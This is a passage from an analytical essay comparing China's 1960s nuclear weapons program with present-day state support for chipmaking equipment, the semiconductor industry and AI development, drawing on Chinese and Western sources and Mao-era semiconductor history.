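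The technical objection is stronger. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese EUV machines will be in large-scale use. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but commercial chip production with them began only in 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on some 5,100 suppliers. The forecast therefore starts from the late 2030s. If the Shenzhen prototype had already been as good as ASML's 2006 machines, the same 13-year wait would end in 2038.

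That estimate rests on a single company's experience, and China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters he had no doubt that China could do it and that the only question was when. The official dates are also closer to the forecast than they seem, because 2028 and 2030 are for working chips from a prototype, while the late 2030s are for mass-producing chips at a profit.

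In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimated that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips (Ifeng, *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年*, 2026). He had given the same range in 2024, before the prototype existed. The head of Zeiss's chip business called 15 years a reasonable estimate for EUV but admitted that Chinese progress was hard to measure (Kwon, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*, 2026). Both men know the technology well, but they also oppose tighter controls on the older machines that ASML still sells to China, and a long Chinese delay makes those sales look safer.

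Those older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them can make fairly advanced chips if chipmakers expose each layer several times, but this raises costs and causes more defects. China is further along with DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun producing its own advanced DUV machines by July 2026, though only for limited commercial use.

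Huawei is again the coordinator. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation which found that Huawei invests in the equipment makers and helps get their machines into factories, including those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The analyst Lin Qingyuan told the newspaper that the work needed "a central orchestrating power" because thousands of suppliers and customers had to move together. Zhou Enlai's commission did a similar job for the bomb, but it could give orders, while Huawei has to rely on its money and its influence as a customer. The leading Chinese machine also uses Zeiss lenses, even though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. In 1960, by contrast, the Lanzhou uranium plant had foreign machines and needed a Chinese membrane.

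### What state money has bought in chips

Most state support for chips looks more like investment than like the bomb program. The government and state-owned companies have created three national chip funds, with 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Together the funds total almost $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. They buy shares in companies such as SMIC and the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory, which also raise private money and sell to ordinary customers. Local governments have added their own funds, tax breaks and cheap land.

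The third fund has given priority to chipmaking equipment, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a sceptical commentary published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the Reuters investigation. The commentary also repeats a claim that China would invest $43 billion in EUV alone, which is hard to believe because it would take up nearly all of a fund meant for the whole industry.

The best-known benchmark for China's chip industry is 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set that target for core components and basic materials in general, and officials and analysts later applied it to chips. The research firm TechInsights estimated that factories in China made chips worth about 23 percent of the Chinese market in 2023. That figure overstates the share of Chinese companies because it includes plants owned by foreign companies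 such as Samsung and SK Hynix. An earlier estimate using the same method was 16.7 percent for 2021, with Chinese-owned companies supplying only about 6.6 percent of the market. China's share has grown, but far too slowly to reach 70 percent by 2025.

China's progress varies widely by type of chip, which an overall percentage doesn't show. Chinese companies have done well in older chips and in memory. SMIC has also made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, which CSIS attributes to DUV machines that SMIC bought from ASML before the controls tightened. Cheung cites Chinese assessments that are just as mixed. In 2018, a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 chokepoint technologies, which China had to import and foreign governments could cut off. By 2023, Chinese media counted only 14 remaining. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering had placed chips among the five industries furthest behind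 the world's leaders, and a 2023 update forecast that all five would still be behind in 2030.

Some of the money went to failed projects. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017 by people with no record in chipmaking, planned to spend 128 billion yuan and won the support of a district government. It hired a former senior executive of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, and bought an ASML machine, which it then mortgaged to a bank. The project collapsed in 2020 without making a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that owned Yangtze Memory's parent, borrowed heavily for acquisitions and defaulted on its bonds the same year. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the national fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu. In 2025, a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

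CSIS sees such failures as part of a pattern in which local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention by announcing breakthroughs. As a result, money is spread across duplicate projects, and some that cannot work keep getting funded. Its main example is Xizhi, a machine from Hangzhou that draws circuits with an electron beam. It is precise and useful for research, but because it draws point by point, it is far too slow for mass production. CSIS was less reliable on EUV, which it described as firmly out of China's reach when the Shenzhen prototype was already running. The same system produced both Wuhan Hongxin and the Shenzhen machine, so neither alone shows how well the system works.

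### Who pays for Chinese AI

The companies that develop China's best-known AI models are mostly private. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 and directed its research, and High-Flyer's profits paid for the work behind the model that made it famous in January 2025. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud computing company with shareholders around the world, develops the Qwen models. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance and Tencent also pay for AI with money from their own businesses.

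State investors have a larger role in some smaller companies. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, took money from funds owned by several city governments as well as from Alibaba and Tencent, then sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, created in 2025 with money from the third chip fund, gives the state another way to invest in the industry. The companies compete for customers and staff rather than each building a part of one model assigned by a ministry, and several publish their models for anyone to download.

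The state's biggest contribution is computing infrastructure. It is linking data centres into a national network built around eight hubs and moving some computing to western and northern regions with plenty of wind and solar power. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). (One exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second.) This figure is a national total, so it doesn't show how much computing power the state owns.

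In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a far more centralised plan. Unnamed sources said the government was drafting a blueprint to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State telecoms companies would run most of them, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. Government bonds and state funds would supply most of the money. The talks were at an early stage, and the details could change.

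Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), a note from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, traced the $295 billion figure to an official briefing in January 2025. At that briefing, the deputy head of the National Data Administration forecast that investment in data infrastructure would be about 400 billion yuan a year, or 2 trillion over five years (Fan, 2025, *National data infra design underway*). His forecast covered networks and data security as well as computing, and referred to investment that the policy would attract from various sources, whereas Bloomberg's sources described state-led spending on data centres. The matching totals make Trivium's explanation plausible, but the 80 percent requirement and the reliance on government debt go well beyond the 2025 forecast. It is therefore better to treat the $295 billion as an old estimate attached to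 a newer, unfinished plan than as a new commitment.

China's planned spending is also modest by current standards. Trivium puts it at roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026. The Chinese figure excludes spending by private companies, and Alibaba's announced budget alone equals about a third of that figure.

The state also makes demands. Developers must register public chatbots with regulators and keep the chatbots' output within political limits. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Beijing has also discouraged or blocked purchases of Nvidia's chips, including some that Washington allowed the company to sell. In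 May 2026, according to Bloomberg, nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which made it easier for buyers in sensitive sectors to adopt them.

These measures come closest to mobilising AI in the hardware that models depend on. The state can decide which chips go into a state-funded data centre and pay for years of work on a machine with no customers. It has less control over how a company builds a good model. According to the *Financial Times*, officials encouraged DeepSeek in 2025 to train its next model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

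## How do the conditions of the 1960s differ from those of chips and AI?

The bomb program had a fixed goal, one customer and no need to sell anything. A few chip projects today come close to those conditions, but most of the chip industry does not, and AI is even further from them. Li and Yu describe three features that the old whole-nation projects usually shared: a single clear goal, a person or organisation plainly responsible for reaching it, and freedom from economic cost limits. Their examples include the American Manhattan and Apollo projects, so these features characterize a type of project rather than a political system.

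### Goal, responsibility and cost

The bomb had an obvious test of success, and so does the Shenzhen EUV machine, which will either print working chips or not, but the chip industry as a whole has no such test. In *关于后摩尔时代我国集成电路制造领域的一些思考* (Wu and Zheng, 2023), two Chinese engineers write that the competition is not about one generation of manufacturing or any single technology. A working EUV machine would still leave other gaps, because China also lacks design software and people trained to use it (Xu and Zhang, 2024, *数字经济的基石*).

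AI developers want models that are more capable, cheaper to run and easier to fit into a particular business, and they often have to trade one of these for another. A government could declare human-level AI its single goal, but researchers disagree about what would count as reaching it.

Responsibility is the condition that most closely matches the 1960s. Huawei coordinates the EUV work under a senior party leader, and each national consortium has a lead organisation. In the wider chip industry, ministries, investment funds and local governments each control a part, and their aims sometimes differ. According to *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (Tiffert, 2023), provincial and local governments often passed over Chinese chipmakers to court foreign ones such as Intel and Samsung, which had better technology and carried less risk. In AI, each company is responsible for its own model, with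 nobody responsible for all of them. That may be an advantage, since one company's mistake does not stop the others.

The bomb program had cost limits, as the 1961 argument over suspending it showed, but it never had to earn its money back. Neither does the EUV project while it remains in the laboratory. A factory that used the machine would have to cover the cost of parts, power and defective chips, or find someone else to pay. The Chinese state has been willing to pay a great deal. Tiffert cites an OECD calculation that subsidies equalled 40 percent of revenue at SMIC between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 3 percent at Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

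The new-type system is supposed to direct money partly by commercial value, but Li and Yu warn that if it follows the market too closely, it will neglect the same risky work that companies avoid. They don't say how officials should tell a necessary loss from a wasteful one.

### From a working device to a product

Several other conditions have changed too.

| Condition | Bomb program | Advanced chips | AI models |
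|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed, and already reached by others | Moves with each generation | Moves within months |
| Output | A few working devices | Millions of chips at low cost | Services that people use every day |
| Customer | The state | Mainly companies and consumers | Mainly companies and consumers |
| Foreign supplies | Very few after 1960 | Machines, materials and software | Chips and published research |
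| Staff | Assigned by the state | Hired, and able to leave | Hired, and mostly able to leave |
| Organisation | One program with divided tasks | Rival firms and some state-led projects | Rival firms |

The most important difference is that chip technology keeps advancing. A bomb based on 1940s physics was still a formidable weapon in 1964, whereas a chip loses much of its value once competitors sell a better one. In a 2021 newspaper interview, *积极理性应对全球半导体产业变局*, Ye Tianchun, a vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said he thought China could fix some of its weaknesses in two or three years, but that they would return unless the work kept up with the technology. Tiffert's history of the industry from 1990 to 2014 supports this view. Chinese chipmakers advanced quickly but failed to catch up, because foreign companies moved faster and each new generation was harder to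 enter.

In a 2025 essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation in Shenzhen, argues that AI moves even faster, and that China is weak at original breakthroughs but strong at improving and spreading existing technology. If he is right, Chinese companies can stay close to a moving frontier by learning from whoever is ahead, much as the bomb designers learned from foreign publications. Learning from the leader works less well when followers cannot take the same route. In *面向“十五五”的半导体装备的挑战与机遇*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) want China's chip equipment makers to stop merely replacing foreign products and try new technical routes, such as building circuits in three dimensions. They would then lack the assurance the bomb designers had that someone else had already made the idea work.

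Mass production is a separate problem from invention. Chipmakers measure their success at it by yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 steps and 99.9 percent of chips survive each one. The share that survives them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Raising the survival rate to 99.99 percent at each step would lift the yield to about 90 percent. Since a factory spends nearly as much on a bad chip as on a good one, each working chip would cost less than half as much. Engineers find such small improvements by running a production line for years, and they need customers who will buy enough chips to keep it running.

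A state that is the only customer may not buy enough. Wei Shaojun, a chip specialist at Tsinghua University, complained in *发展高端芯片不能自娱自乐* (2018) that sales of Chinese processors in the protected government market brought in too little to pay for even one production run. Customers also find faults that designers miss. Writing after the American ban on sales to ZTE, the computer scientist Li Guojie (2018) considered testing products in use, accumulated experience and a network of compatible products as important as the core technology. He thought that China could not replace all its imported chips and did not need to.

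For decades, Chinese companies had little reason to test domestic equipment. Li and Yu trace part of today's dependence on foreign equipment to China's success as an exporter. Its high-technology factories joined the supply chains of multinational companies and bought what those companies used, so they rarely worked with Chinese suppliers or laboratories. The 1960s program could not rely on foreign suppliers in this way after the Soviet Union withdrew.

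The state can no longer order people to stay in their jobs, either. SMIC lost 17 percent of its employees in 2020, according to Tiffert, and engineers on production lines were leaving for design jobs with better pay and shorter hours. About 210,000 students graduated that year in subjects related to semiconductors, but fewer than 14 percent entered the industry. Freedom of movement has also helped China. A 2019 report estimated that more than 3,000 engineers had moved there from Taiwan, for two or three times their old salaries.

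### Why Mao-era semiconductors fell behind

China planned for semiconductors at the same time as the bomb and with some of the same methods, so their history helps test the argument so far. The 1956 science plan included semiconductors among its twelve priorities. That July, the government issued secret "urgent measures" to speed up work on semiconductors, computers, radio electronics and automation.

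Early results were good. Wu and Qian (2021), in *中国半导体工业技术体系的起步与成长（1949—1978）*, date China's first transistor to November 1956. Five universities pooled their teachers at Peking University for a semiconductor course that produced 241 graduates in two years. In 1965, seven years after the first American one, Chinese researchers made an integrated circuit, which combines several transistors and other parts on one piece of material. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, quotes a judgement that China's industry was by then "at least as sophisticated as Japan". That can only be true of the laboratories, since Japanese companies were already exporting millions of transistor radios.

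The weapons program did a lot for this young industry. Chinese scientists ran the main calculations for the atomic bomb on the 104, a computer copied from a Soviet design that performed 10,000 operations a second. Staff did use abacuses for some minor problems, but Xu and Si (2025), in *“两弹一星”与中国计算机*, call the popular story that the bomb was designed with them misleading. Time on the 104 was so scarce that in 1960 the hydrogen-bomb physicist Yu Min and his group got six hours a week. The weapons designers pressed for faster machines and advised on their design. By 1967 the Academy of Sciences had built the 109C, which was more than ten times as fast, and two of these machines served the nuclear and missile programs for nearly 20 years.

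These computers needed better transistors. In *From Germanium to Silicon Transistors*, Wu and Ning (2022) credit the bomb and missile programs with China's rapid move from germanium to silicon, the material later used in integrated circuits. The industry gained a demanding customer, trained staff and a sound technical base.

The program did not create a large market for computers. Xu and Si count just over 600 computers in the successive models that factories built for it. With so few machines, engineers could make up for bad components by hand. In the summer of 1969, staff at a satellite-tracking station in Hunan replaced more than 1,000 faulty diodes in little over a month. In March 1977, a control computer failed ten minutes before a missile launch, and two engineers repaired it just in time. This was impressive work, but manufacturers of mass-market goods such as televisions cannot rely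 on engineers to keep every unit running.

By then, China was far behind in production. In 1977 Wang Shouwu, one of the founders of Chinese semiconductor research, told a meeting chaired by Deng Xiaoping that China's 600 or more semiconductor factories made less than a tenth as many integrated circuits in a year as one Japanese factory with 2,000 workers made in a month. At those rates, the Japanese factory made at least 120 times as many as all of China. VerWey counts only about 40 Chinese factories in the 1970s, so the definitions must differ, but he finds that most of them made simple diodes and transistors.

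Red Sails' *Emergency Measures* (2019), a translation of a partisan Chinese essay, gives a more favorable account of the Mao-era approach. It presents the 1956 measures as a model for Huawei under American sanctions, and says China achieved large-scale integrated circuits in 1972, only four years after the United States. The essay compares the dates of first successes, while Wang compared output, and a country that achieves a technology only four years late can still be far behind in producing it.

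Politics caused some of the damage. During the Cultural Revolution, colleges that trained electronics engineers admitted no new students until 1971. In a campaign called the Third Front, which began in 1964, the government also moved factories into remote mountains to protect them from attack. The number of electronics enterprises grew from 461 in 1965 to 2,531 in 1970, but many of the new ones had poor transport and no suitable suppliers nearby. Wu and Qian report that enterprises under central control took 248 days to turn over their working capital in 1965 and 712 days in 1968.

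Yet the hydrogen bomb and the satellite succeeded during the same years of upheaval. One likely reason is that Zhou Enlai could protect a limited number of defence institutes and scientists, but nobody could protect hundreds of factories and everything they depended on.

Organisation was also a weakness. VerWey notes that state laboratories did the research and separate state factories did the manufacturing, usually in different places, so new designs were slow to reach production. ISDP's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of the industry's links with defence, likewise finds strong chains of command from the top but weak contact between researchers, factories and military users. Zhou's commission could make up for weak contact on the bomb by dealing with problems one at a time, but it could hardly have done so for thousands of electronic products.

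Planners were also slow to abandon a losing technology. Around 1958, Chinese specialists had agreed that institutes in the north would concentrate on silicon and those in the south on germanium. The state kept assigning germanium and gallium arsenide work to a research institute in Nanjing long after silicon had pulled ahead, and the institute did not turn mainly to silicon until the late 1980s. The state's choice between uranium and plutonium in the bomb program had held, whereas a sensible choice about semiconductors in 1958 was out of date within a few years.

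Wu and Qian give most weight to the neglect of civilian buyers. In their account, the armed forces wanted reliable equipment and found individual transistors more dependable than early integrated circuits. Western companies sold integrated circuits in consumer goods and used the profits to develop the next generation. But military demand can get a chip industry started, as it did in the United States, where the government bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, largely for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968, other customers were buying more than half of American output, whereas China had few such customers.

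By 1985, Chinese state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan, but VerWey reports that only Factory 742 in Wuxi met its production targets. Its success supports the point about customers. According to Dai Hui's history of the Wuxi industry, the factory bought a line from Toshiba for $66 million in 1980–82 to make circuits for televisions, which Chinese households were starting to buy in large numbers. Foreign equipment alone was not enough for the other factories. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20 to 40 percent.

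### Could the old methods work again?

Export controls are the best argument that Chinese chip companies could come to rely on one another. Lu Feng, the Peking University scholar who has written on Zhou's commission, makes the case in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*. He wants these companies to buy from and sell to one another, and he expects American controls to make that decision easier. The argument is good because it addresses the weakness that Li and Yu identify. A chipmaker that cannot buy a foreign machine has to help a Chinese supplier improve its own.

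China's isolation today is far from complete, however. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the current controls with CoCom, the arrangement through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War. The Soviet Union obtained many banned products, and fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread what it acquired. The current controls leak too, as the second-hand ASML parts in the Shenzhen prototype show, and Chinese companies are much better at using what gets through. These leaks make Chinese success more likely, but that success would owe less to 1960s-style self-reliance. The comparison with the 1960s is stronger for complete EUV machines, where the controls have held.

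Building an EUV machine is also a bounded goal, even if building a whole chip industry is not. Liu, Liu and Wang (2024), in *中国科技攻关组织方式*, argue that the best way to organise research depends on how complex the technology is and what kind of demand it serves. By that standard, a state-led team is suited to developing the machine. The difficulty comes later, when factories must run it cheaply and reliably, a step that took ASML 13 years. But Beijing may not need commercial success. If it wants only a limited supply of advanced chips for the armed forces or state data centres, it can accept low yields and cover the extra cost, which makes the objection about cost much weaker.

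China is also much richer and better staffed than it was in 1960. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era Is a Bet on Disruptive Innovation* (2025) describes it as the only country besides the United States with capabilities at every stage of the chip supply chain, and reports that chip design revenue grew 156 percent between 2018 and 2024. Ye said in 2021 that foreign governments could hurt the industry but no longer kill it. Memory-chip makers have done particularly well. In 2022 Yangtze Memory became the first company to release flash memory chips with more than 200 layers. VerWey's 2019 forecast that China would fail to become competitive in advanced chips therefore looks too sweeping.

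Wealth makes waste easier to hide, though. The Diplomat's *The Future of the China-US Chip War* (2023) warns of a repeat of the Third Front, a campaign that cost more than 200 billion yuan and left behind companies that survived for decades on loans and subsidies. One of them, a heavy machinery maker in Sichuan, had lost over $2 billion by 2015. The comparison is only partly fair, because today's chip factories are mostly in large cities near suppliers and customers. It is more convincing when applied to local governments' reluctance to close failing companies. The article predicts isolated breakthroughs without a broad rise in productivity. That is a serious criticism of economic policy, but an isolated breakthrough may be enough for a government that wants one particular machine.

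Defenders of the new-type system can reply that it was designed to avoid these problems by adding markets. Li and Yu find encouragement in the United States, where in 2012 the Obama administration began setting up the advanced manufacturing research institutes now called Manufacturing USA. The federal government typically gave each institute $70 million to $120 million over five to seven years, required partners to at least match it, and then cut its support so that the institute had to fund itself. The first 16 institutes drew $2.4 billion from partners and $1.2 billion from the federal government. This is a sensible way to test whether anyone else values the work. But these institutes help companies develop and share new methods, and none of them had to reproduce a machine that the rest of the world refused to sell.

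Tiffert doubts that China can combine the two approaches so neatly. The state protects some chip companies from foreign competition and expects others to compete abroad, and he argues that protection has reduced efficiency and innovation where China most needs them. High-speed rail is a partial counterexample. VerWey counts it among China's industrial successes and notes that reverse engineering contributed. But the main customer was the state railway, which could place large orders and stay with its suppliers while they learned. Chip buyers are more varied and have more alternatives.

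The economist Xu Chenggang argues in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* (2018) that every revolutionary technology has come from entrepreneurs competing in markets, and that planning cannot produce innovation in AI. His history is too simple, since nuclear energy is an obvious exception and government buyers were vital to the first integrated circuits. His argument is stronger for AI itself, because nobody knows in advance which method will work best and a planner could easily commit the country to the wrong one.

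Huang thinks heavy spending on basic research suits China poorly. He thinks government departments and state-owned companies should instead create demand by using AI, which would give private developers a reason to improve it. He also advises against trying to make everything at home, because companies that are good at applying technology need open markets. Under his proposal, the state would be one large customer among many, and the companies would decide what to build.
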